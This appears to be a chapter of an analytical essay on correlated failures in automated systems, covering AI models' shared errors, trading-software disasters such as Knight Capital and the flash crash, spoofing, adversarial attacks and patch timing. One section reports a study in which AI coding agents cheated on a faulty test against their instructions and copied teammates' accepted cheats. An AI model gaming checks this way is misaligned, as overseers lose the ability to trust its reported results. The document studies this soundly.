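*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the 1986 experiment with AI models, which have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. The experiment used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. More than half of these never failed in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical error, computing the circle through three points when the specification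 called for the smallest circle containing them.

Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But 68 percent of the 17,296 possible trios never failed, while the rest failed about 416 times each. In most of the trios that failed, presumably, two programs with the same fault had outvoted a correct one.

Models also make similar mistakes when they answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors.

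Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. One model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. To show how much this matters, the researchers converted a group of judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

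Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For six leading models ρ was 0.44, so the six were equivalent to 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44), or about 1.9 independent judges. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because at that correlation the equivalent number of independent judges cannot exceed 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

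AI models' errors seem to be more strongly correlated than people's, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini at 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Some pairs of models are less alike. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of one group of models had an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. A buyer who wants variety therefore has to measure it for the particular models and task.

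These tests may also exaggerate the danger to a fleet. A benchmark gives every model the same question, while two drones on different missions will rarely see the same thing. The results apply better when an enemy shows every drone the same decoy.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Machines that start out behaving differently may still fail together if they learn from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most running the same OpenAI model. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade cheating, such as making the program return whatever answer the faulty test expected. An agent that could not complete the task was meant to stop and explain why.

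Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

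Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent in three rounds when the honest agents that Vaid had planted stayed silent, but was 12 percent after three rounds when they posted warnings.

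Testing these agents one at a time would have given a developer an estimated failure rate of 7 percent, which would have been wrong by a factor of 13 for a team with one accepted cheat in its files. This is a different problem from an unrealistic test, because the agents had the same instructions and abilities in both settings and the only change was that they worked in a team instead of alone.

The experiments are narrow, though. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The habit did not always last. All 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than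 OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

### Mixing suppliers and staggering updates

Supporters of automation can reply that the navy doesn't have to run the same program on all 100 boats, since it could buy 50 from each of two suppliers. Suppose each supplier's software has a 1 percent chance of a fault that disables all 50 of its boats. The table shows the possible losses if the two suppliers' faults are unrelated, and if one supplier's software fails in 30 percent of the campaigns in which the other's does.

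| Fleet | No boats fail | 50 boats fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 99% | – | 1% |
| Two suppliers, unrelated faults | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| Two suppliers, related faults | 98.3% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

In every row, the average loss is one boat. Using two suppliers makes the navy much less likely to lose everything but more likely to lose half, which is worthwhile if 50 boats can still carry out the mission. Related faults remove much, but not all, of the benefit.

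How correlated the faults are depends on which programs the navy combines. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. The pairs with the most different writing patterns had about half as much correlated failure beyond chance as the most similar pairs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested voting among five AI-written programs. Voting achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from different models, and 24 percent when they all came from one model. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program has to accept, so using different models may help least in the situations that testers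 are most likely to miss.

Variety also costs money. According to Shape of Code, the cost of writing independent versions of a program has traditionally risen roughly in proportion to their number. AI has made the writing much cheaper, but a navy with two kinds of boat still needs two sets of spare parts and two kinds of training. Each program also gets only half the use, so the navy would take twice as long to build the failure-free record it needs to trust either program.

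The additional programs may also be worse than the original ones. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to their six leading ones and raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the best three alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

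A simpler use of variety is to run two different programs and stop whenever they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and the lights turn red if the results differ. This works well where stopping is safe, but a ship that stops defending itself when its programs disagree may be hit by a missile. Comparing the programs also doesn't reveal a fault they share, because both then make the same mistake.

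Staggering updates is simpler. If the navy installs new software on ten boats and waits a week, it loses ten boats instead of 100 to an update that disables engines within a day. This does little against a fault that appears only on a certain date or when an enemy sends a certain signal, because the ten boats will run normally until the others have the same software. While the navy waits, the other 90 boats still have whatever problem the update was meant to fix.

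Armed forces could learn much more about shared faults without waiting for a disaster. They could feed the same recorded sensor data, including attempts at deception, to each supplier's program and count how often the programs fail at the same moments. They could also record, for every real fault, how many units had it, how many failed and how quickly. If joint failures were rarely more common than if the programs failed independently, mixing suppliers would protect well against losing a whole fleet. If they were four to ten times as common, as in the experiments with the missile-defence program, the navy would have to assume that a second supplier protects it much less than it would if failures were independent. The rarest shared faults would probably not show up in such records, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave, so it would be safer to guard against them by limiting how many units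 operate at once.

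## What runaway trading systems have cost their owners

Trading firms weigh the same two losses as a ship's crew, but they see the results of their choice far more often. They measure both losses in money, and they compete on speed whenever the market is open. A firm can lose money to faster rivals by reacting too slowly, or to whoever takes the other side of mistaken trades when its software misfires.

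A market maker, a firm that offers both to buy and to sell, might offer to buy a share at 99 pence and sell it at 101. If news makes the share worth 105 pence, the firm has to cancel its offer to sell at 101 quickly. A rival who accepts the offer a few millionths of a second before the firm cancels it makes 4 pence a share. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this race as a prisoner's dilemma. Every firm has to buy speed to protect itself, and investors cover the cost through worse prices.

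### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed Knight's worst day in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The failure was in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

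On 3 July 2012 the SEC approved a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to open on 1 August. According to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), the programme offered brokers payments much like those that Knight and others had long used to draw trades away from the exchange. So Knight had good reason to be ready on the first day.

Knight's programmers wrote new code to replace an old feature called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. They also reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, so that "yes" would switch on the new feature instead of Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe only if the old code was gone from every machine. Power Peg had also become more dangerous. It used to count the shares it had traded and stop once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the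 counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of staff about an error in SMARS, described as "Power Peg disabled." It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.

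When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders with nothing to stop it. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

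Senior staff at Knight saw the positions grow from the opening. The positions were in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million would probably have halted the system within seconds. Knight lost about 7 cents per dollar of position, and at that rate a $2 million position would have lost about $140,000. One of the firm's trading groups already had such a stop for some of its strategies.

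Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading. They reasonably but wrongly suspected the newest code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which let Power Peg run on those servers too and worsened the flood of orders. Disconnecting the system from the market was the one remedy that did not require finding the cause, but Knight had no written guidance on when to do so.

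The accident fits the pattern Perrow described, in which small faults combine to cause a large failure. The leftover code, the moved counter, the missed server and the unconnected limit would each have done little harm alone. But this accident was easy to prevent, like those Perrow declined to call normal. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have averted it, and that would hardly have delayed the launch.

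Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million on the Monday. Knight fixed that desk's system without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Losses at other firms

HanMag Securities, a small South Korean broker, failed much faster. On 12 December 2013, an employee setting up its trading program entered zero instead of 365, according to PostTrade 360's *This Korean member default in 2013 is still a cautionary tale* (2025). The program then divided by zero and made thousands of bad options trades. New York Institute of Finance's *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures* puts the loss at 46.2 billion won (about $45 million) in 143 seconds. HanMag had only 20 billion won of its own capital.

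Others had to pay much of the rest. *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error* reports that all members of the exchange's derivatives market lost part of what they had paid into a shared default fund. According to Bizhankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds*, a foreign hedge fund made more than 36 billion won from the mistake and defeated a lawsuit to recover it. The exchange got back 3.4 billion of the 41.1 billion won that HanMag owed it. The owners can lose no more than the firm's capital, but the damage may exceed that, so a firm that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such failures.

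A software flaw at Everbright Securities in Shanghai generated 23.4 billion yuan of mistaken buy orders on 16 August 2013. Orders worth 7.27 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) went through, according to China Daily's *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (2013). The main Shanghai share index rose almost 6 percent within minutes. Everbright had to pull power plugs to stop the trading, according to Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013).

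Everbright then bet on falling prices before it told the public what had happened, and made 87.2 million yuan, according to CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013). The regulator treated this as insider trading, fined the firm 523 million yuan (about $86 million) for it rather than for the original fault, and banned four managers from the industry for life.

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered that figure as a quantity instead of a value, creating an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's software had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). An index of European shares fell just over 4 percent. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million. A second British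 regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined it another £33.9 million, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

Jane Street, a firm known for algorithmic trading, lost $15 billion in July 2026, more than 30 times as much as Knight. The loss came from investments that people chose, not from a runaway program. World Socialist Web Site's *Significant loss by major Wall Street trading firm* (2026) traces about $7 billion of it to a stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to bet on AI companies, and the rest to other AI shares. AI trading agents do make errors, but the losses can be much smaller. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes a bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, and warns that users are responsible for such errors.

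### What slower traders lose to faster ones

Losses from slowness are harder to see because public trading records leave out orders that arrived too late. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) identified these orders from 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, covering the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race whenever at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same moment and at least one succeeded and one failed.

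Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about 537 races a day, roughly one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms won 82 percent of them. Those six accepted about 80 percent of the offers taken in races but had made only 42 percent of them, so much of the racing consisted of the fastest firms trading against other firms' outdated offers.

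The average race was worth only about £2. The winners' profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 42 pence per £10,000 traded, which is about £60 million a year in Britain. Extrapolating from this, Aquilina and colleagues estimate a total of around $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). They think ordinary savers need not worry about this, but that eliminating such races would cut the cost of trading by 17 percent, which is a lot for a large investor.

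The data are eleven years old, but races probably still happen. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) treats races as the leading explanation for US futures orders that arrive millionths of a second apart. The public data it uses leave out failed orders, so they are not enough to confirm this.

### Comparing the two

Knight, HanMag and Citigroup together lost about $550 million over the 11 years from 2012 to 2022, or $50 million a year. Losses to faster traders are $5 billion a year, about a hundred times as much. The comparison is very rough, but it seems to support the view that slowness is the greater danger.

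The list of accidents is surely incomplete, since firms have little reason to publicise smaller ones, and I have no trading loss to add for Everbright. The $5 billion figure is a larger problem for the comparison, because automation doesn't avoid that loss. Races exist because firms automated, and a firm that becomes faster mostly passes its losses on to a slower one. For one firm, the relevant figure is what it would save by being faster than it is now.

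Suppose a firm trades $250 billion of shares a year and pays the average cost of 0.42 basis points, or $10.5 million. A faster system would save all of that but might fail as Knight's did, at a cost of $460 million. The firm would break even if the chance of such a failure were 10.5 / 460, or about 1 in 44 per year. If an automatic stop limited the loss to $5 million per failure, the faster system would be worthwhile even if it failed twice a year.

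The comparison also leaves out the firms that had no accident. If 100 firms had traded automatically on 250 days a year for those 11 years, they would have had 275,000 firm-days, and the four accidents would make the rate about 1 per 70,000 firm-days. The true number of firms may be quite different, but the rate should include the uneventful days, as with the Patriot batteries.

The cost of races also leaves out what automation earns. A firm that still employed people to shout prices across a trading floor would lose nearly all its business, far more than 42 pence in every £10,000. Aquilina and colleagues note that the move to electronic markets has, on the whole, clearly made trading cheaper. Jane Street's trading revenue was about $40 billion in 2025, nearly 90 times what Knight lost, according to Financial Times figures quoted by the World Socialist Web Site. With so much revenue at stake,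 no large firm would respond to Knight's accident by giving up its computers, even though some of that revenue came from human judgement.

### Rule 15c3-5 and automatic stops

Regulators tried to make firms limit the damage. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, six months after the flash crash, in which US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Brokers must have controls that block orders with the wrong price or size, duplicate orders, and orders that would take them past preset financial limits. They must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

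The rule had applied for over a year when Knight's system ran away. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied, but the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate that, through a drafting error, stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, about a fortieth of what the accident had already cost. The rule did not get Knight to install the stops, so the case is not evidence that the stops would have failed.

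Citigroup's accident is a better test of the stops, because several were in place. The $444 billion ended up as follows:

| What happened to the order | Amount |
|---|---|
| Order-entry software blocked it | $248 billion |
| Trading software blocked it | $7 billion |
| Trading software suspended it during the sale | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled it | about $25 billion |
| The software sold it | $1.4 billion |

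Automatic limits stopped about 94 percent of the order, but warnings that the trader could override stopped none of it. The software put 711 messages in one pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader dismissed every warning that could be dismissed. A second window showed the total as $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK." The team that should have watched the sale was standing in for absent colleagues and did not pass on 284 alerts. Another team emailed them about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The cancellation still helped because the software was spreading the sale over the whole day.

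Citigroup had set a firm limit on the total size of such an order for its New York desk in 2013, but its London desk had none. The bank had also loosened one of the trading software's limits when markets became volatile at the start of the Covid pandemic, and it failed to review whether the new level was still effective. Commanders who lift a cap in an emergency could easily fail to review it too.

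The usefulness of a limit also depends on what it measures. After HanMag's collapse, the Korean authorities announced stronger internal controls at brokers, a ban on futures and options orders too far from the latest price, and a power for the exchange to cancel dangerous trades, in the FSC's *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions* (2014). Since 2016 brokers have also had a kill switch that cancels their pending orders and blocks new ones. A price limit would probably have stopped many of HanMag's orders, which were at abnormal prices. It would have done little at Everbright, where every order met the exchange's rules on price and size, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*. Knight had a price limit too, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, and only a limit on the total would have caught all three firms'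 errors.

Firms cannot count on an exchange to limit their losses. The Shanghai exchange did not halt trading, because it doubted that it had the legal power and the worst swings were over quickly. It let the trades stand partly because cancelling them would have hurt investors who had sold at high prices. The Korean exchange refused HanMag's request to delay settlement. According to Euro2day, an exchange official told the Financial Times that HanMag had applied to cancel only one order, and that the loss on it was below the minimum for intervention.

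A program can add up a firm's total position separately, without delaying each order, and cut off trading when the position passes a limit. This matters because races are decided by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and a check that delayed each order by that much could lose them. A few extra orders would get through before the stop, but far fewer than Knight's 4 million trades. The bigger drawback is that the stop may trip on a busy day when nothing is wrong. The firm then loses some profit and may be stuck for a while with shares it meant to sell. It can usually survive that, so the case for automatic stops is stronger in trading than in air defence.

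Regulators could test the argument for looser limits by having firms report every time an automatic limit stopped their trading, whether the stopped orders were mistaken, and how many orders they sent in total. The reports would give a failure rate that included uneventful days and show how often the stops interrupted sound trading. If false stops were rare and cost little, firms would have little reason to trade without automatic limits. If they were common in volatile markets, when trading is often most profitable, firms would have a better argument for looser limits.

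## Whether an adversary can trigger the failure

The faults at Knight and HanMag were accidents, and the traders who profited from them simply happened to be on the other side. An opponent can also cause a failure on purpose. A failure rate is then a poor guide, because it is an average over ordinary situations, while an opponent looks for the rare situation in which the system fails and recreates it as often as possible. The loss to expect depends on other quantities:

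expected loss from deception = chance that the opponent finds a weakness × uses before the defender stops them × harm per use

In the invented example of a ship on patrol, automatic fire saved 12 lives and accidents killed almost no one. Suppose the enemy may have found a false signal that makes a friendly aircraft with two people aboard look like a missile. If so, the ship shoots down four aircraft before the crew goes back to approving each shot, and it loses the protection of automatic fire for the rest of the patrol. Automatic fire has then killed eight people and saved no one. Automatic fire is still the better choice unless the chance that the enemy has such a signal is above 60 percent. If the crew takes longer to understand the problem and the ship shoots down 20 aircraft, the limit falls to 23 percent.

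The crew can practise switching the system off quickly, but no test record will show them whether the enemy has such a signal.

### Ways to make a system fail

Scharre says an enemy may try hacking, spoofing or "behavioral hacking." Hacking means breaking into the system. In 2015 two hackers showed they could remotely take over the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. If an intruder can change what a machine does, its past reliability no longer predicts how it will behave.

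Spoofing feeds a system false data without altering its software. In 2013 a University of Texas team, by agreement, sent a yacht in the Mediterranean false satellite-navigation signals that made it seem to be drifting off course. The crew steered to correct the drift, and after several corrections the yacht was hundreds of metres from its intended track, though its chart showed it on course. Interference, not an enemy, created the false missile track that led a Patriot battery to fire in 2003, but an enemy who could create such tracks at will could trigger the same failure without breaking into the system.

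Machine learning gives an adversary more ways to trigger a failure. According to ARI, researchers have used pieces of tape to make image-recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit, and to make self-driving cars swerve towards oncoming traffic. An adversary might also tamper with a targeting system's training data so that it consistently mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. Operators would see nothing wrong, because the system would be working as trained.

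Scharre describes an experiment with a network that recognised ordinary objects about as well as people do. The network also identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. A high score on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence of how a system will handle pictures that someone has designed to fool it.

In behavioural hacking, an opponent exploits its knowledge of how a system will respond. The data may be accurate and the software may work as its designers intended. If a missile battery fires at everything that approaches quickly, an enemy can send cheap drones until the battery runs out of missiles, even though it identifies every drone correctly.

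### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices fell throughout the day on 6 May 2010. At about 2:41 p.m. in New York, they dropped another 5 to 6 percent in under five minutes, and most recovered within about 20 minutes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 in four minutes, and an Apple share sold for almost $100,000.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published a joint explanation that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts that follow an index of 500 large US companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9 percent of the market's trading volume in the previous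 minute, whatever the price. If other traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster, even if few of those traders wanted to keep the contracts.

According to Scharre, the program took 20 minutes to complete a sale that would normally have taken several hours, and someone could have set it to take price and time into account. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the buy orders waiting in the market had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

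Kirilenko and colleagues examined every trade in the contract on that day and the three days before, and found that the fastest traders followed the same pattern during the crash as before it. The firms that buy and sell quickly without building up large positions never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far fewer than the 75,000 on sale. So the fast programs don't seem to have malfunctioned. Their usual small positions had been enough to absorb selling until somebody sold on this scale.

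According to the official account, nobody deceived anyone. A hostile seller could in principle have done the same thing deliberately, but it would have been expensive, because the market recovered so quickly that the seller would have sold nearly $2 billion of contracts too cheaply.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) accused him of spoofing, which in financial markets means placing orders one intends to cancel. In Scharre's terms this is closer to behavioural hacking, because the exchange reported the orders accurately and Sarao relied on how others would react to them.

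The exchange shows everyone the orders waiting near the current price. If there are many more sell orders than buy orders, traders may expect the price to fall and so sell, and many trading programs look for the same imbalance. Sarao's software placed very large sell orders a little above the market price and kept moving them so that hardly any were filled. According to the CFTC, the price usually dipped while these orders were in place and recovered once he cancelled them, and he made money on both the fall and the recovery. He used the software on at least 442 days and earned about $40 million from E-minis over roughly five years.

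On the day of the crash, the software was on for more than four hours, and for much of that time its orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all visible sell orders. The longest run ended at 2:40 p.m. in New York, and the sharp fall began at 2:41. The CFTC argued that the false orders had helped to produce an extreme imbalance by then, and the price had fallen 3.6 percent during that run. But the timing is a problem for its case, because the worst of the fall came after Sarao had cancelled those orders, when the price would usually have recovered, though he kept placing and cancelling other large orders until 2:45.

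Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the accusation that Sarao's spoofing caused the crash, using a complete record of the orders near the market price. They measured how the price moved in the five seconds after sell orders increased relative to buy orders, across 34 days in 2010 and 2011. Sell orders for another 2,400 contracts, a typical amount for Sarao, lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) when placed where he usually placed them. The contract fell about 500 basis points in the crash, some 37,000 times as much. They concluded that the spoofing was "highly unlikely" to have caused it, and that a large sale in an already unsettled market was enough to explain the crash.

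Their estimate has the same weakness as an average failure rate, because it shows how the market usually responded to such orders, while the dispute is about how it responded when buyers were disappearing. Aldrich and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that nobody can now disprove that some programs were watching for imbalances away from the current price and that this drove slower traders out of the market.

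They also found that reports of trades in a fund that tracks the same 500 companies arrived later and later as the crash went on. Prices began to recover shortly after the delay reached 90 seconds and the late reports started to be labeled as late. They offer the preliminary idea that traders withdrew because they no longer trusted their data. If so, false information played a part in the crash without anyone meaning to deceive the traders.

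The court case did not settle what caused the crash. In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud and accepted an order to pay more than $38 million. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted contributing to the imbalance of orders that day. His admission is good evidence of what he did, but he was in no better position than anyone else to know why the crash happened. Even the government's expert, quoted in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, wrote only that the software contributed to conditions that "the regulators say" led to it.

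In January 2020 a judge gave Sarao a year of home detention, on top of four months he had already spent in jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

The large sale probably mattered much more than the spoofing. Sarao used his software on hundreds of days and the market collapsed on only one of them, so his false orders can't have been enough by themselves, though they may have worsened the crash. Aldrich and colleagues remark that the market would be alarmingly fragile if such a small trader could cause such a crash. It would be about as worrying if one carelessly set program caused it alone. The evidence that an opponent can exploit automated traders is much stronger for the small price movements Sarao caused on ordinary days.

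### When deception pays

A defender can count on the benefits of a fast automatic system only while the opponent uses more resources to deceive it than the defender loses from the deception. If deceiving it takes less than that, the opponent has a reason to do it repeatedly, and the defender comes out ahead only by stopping the deception early. This assumes that the opponent gains about as much as the defender loses.

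Sarao's emails show how much the cost matters. In early 2009, before his software worked well, other traders kept accepting his false orders, leaving him with trades he didn't want. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2015) quotes him complaining that this was "costing me a lot of money." Once his software could cancel the orders in time, each deception cost him almost nothing.

Suppose a company's security tool blocks any computer that seems to be attacking it, faster than staff could, and saves $2 million a year by stopping break-ins. An opponent learns to make customers' computers look hostile, so the tool blocks them too. Each trick costs the opponent $1,000 and the company $50,000 in lost sales. After 40 tricks, the company has lost as much as the tool saves in a year.

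The company could try to make the trick cost its opponent more than $50,000. Or it could limit the harm, for example by letting the tool block an established customer for only a minute unless an employee confirms the decision. If the trick then costs the company only $500, an opponent motivated by money has little reason to try it. Limiting the harm is easier to get right, because the company knows its own sales much better than its opponent's costs. The limit would do less to deter a state at war, which might spend $1,000 to cause $500 of harm just before a real attack.

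The time it takes to stop an opponent matters too. The exchange first contacted Sarao about suspicious orders in March 2009. On or about 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, it wrote to remind him that orders must be genuine. He was still trading when the police arrested him five years later.

### People, sensors and unpredictable machines

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that not every successful deception counts against it, because people fall for tricks too. People were steering the yacht, and the CFTC says that human traders also watch the balance of orders.

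Scharre thinks people have some protection that machines lack. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably take it for a clumsy enemy trick, and an officer can dismiss target coordinates that match the officer's own base. He was writing in 2016 about software that could only follow its instructions, and a current AI model might well reject such orders too. But a cleverer trick would tend to work on every copy of the model. People and machines make different mistakes, so an opponent usually finds it harder to deceive a machine and an attentive person together, provided the person has time to think. For example, tape on a stop sign might fool a machine but would not fool many drivers.

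Using several kinds of sensor also makes deception harder. A false radar signal does not produce heat, so an enemy must fake both a radar signal and a heat signal, at the same place and time, to fool a battery that has both sensors. If a trick fools the radar half the time and the heat sensor one time in ten, it fools both one time in twenty, provided the two fail independently.

The designers still have to decide what the battery does when its sensors disagree. If it fires only when both detect a missile, the enemy can protect a real missile by hiding it from one of them. If it fires even when only one does, the enemy can make the battery shoot at a friend by fooling a single sensor. A second sensor therefore reduces one kind of loss at the risk of increasing the other, unless the battery has time to ask a person.

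Behavioural hacking depends on predicting what a system will do, so a system that varies its behaviour is harder to hack. A battery could ignore some suspicious objects at random for a few seconds, or change how many missiles it fires at each. Sarao wanted to vary his own orders for a similar reason. He wrote to a programmer that he wanted them in different sizes because people would otherwise notice what he was doing, "rendering my spoofing pointless." According to the Justice Department, he later told British regulators that other traders were manipulating the market around his orders, and that he had paid for a program to disguise his orders.

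Varying a system's behaviour also makes it harder for its own operators to predict. Scharre treats prediction as half of controlling an autonomous system, and the ability to correct it as the other half. Variation also makes the system harder to test, since it may pass by luck. Designers can reduce the problem by varying only choices that are all safe, such as which of two loaded guns fires first, but then the choice may not matter to the enemy.

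Armed forces and companies could measure how vulnerable their systems are by paying skilled testers to attack them. They would need to record how much time and money the testers spent to find a deception that worked repeatedly, how many times it worked before the defenders stopped it, and how much harm it would have done. If testers given a year rarely found one, or if defenders usually stopped it after one or two uses, ordinary failure rates would be a reasonable guide. If testers usually found one within weeks and could use it many times, defenders would have to assume that a determined enemy would too, and rely on limiting the harm.

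The best test of whether Sarao triggered the flash crash would be to replay the day's orders with and without his and see whether the price still collapsed. That would require the programs that reacted to his orders, and Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts do not have them. Regulators could make such a test possible for the next crash by requiring firms to keep a working copy of every trading program they use.

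## Security patches: the risk of attack against the risk of a bad update

The trading programs that Sarao fooled worked as their owners intended. Hackers more often look for a flaw in a program, and the usual defence is a patch, an update from the program's maker that removes the flaw. People who wait to install a patch risk a break-in, which is an adversary-imposed loss, while those who install it at once risk a self-inflicted loss if the patch breaks their systems. Patches come out so often that people can count both kinds of loss, at least in part.

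### The best day to install a patch

A patch is good or bad from the day it comes out, but users need time to find out which. Each day without complaints makes a fault less likely. Meanwhile hackers learn about the flaw and write tools to exploit it, so the risk of a break-in grows. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, advised installing a patch on the first day when:

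chance that the patch is faulty × cost of a faulty patch + cost of installing it ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of a break-in

If installing a patch costs almost nothing, and a bad update and an attack would do about equal damage, the best day to install it is when the falling risk of a bad update meets the rising risk of attack.

To draw the first curve, they examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of software flaws. Software makers had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20, or more than one in six. Half of the faulty patches were discovered within 17.5 days, but one took 500 days. A patch with no reported problem after two and a half weeks therefore still had about one chance in ten of being faulty. Discoveries slowed noticeably after 10 days and again after 30, so the paper suggests applying a patch 10 or 30 days after its release.

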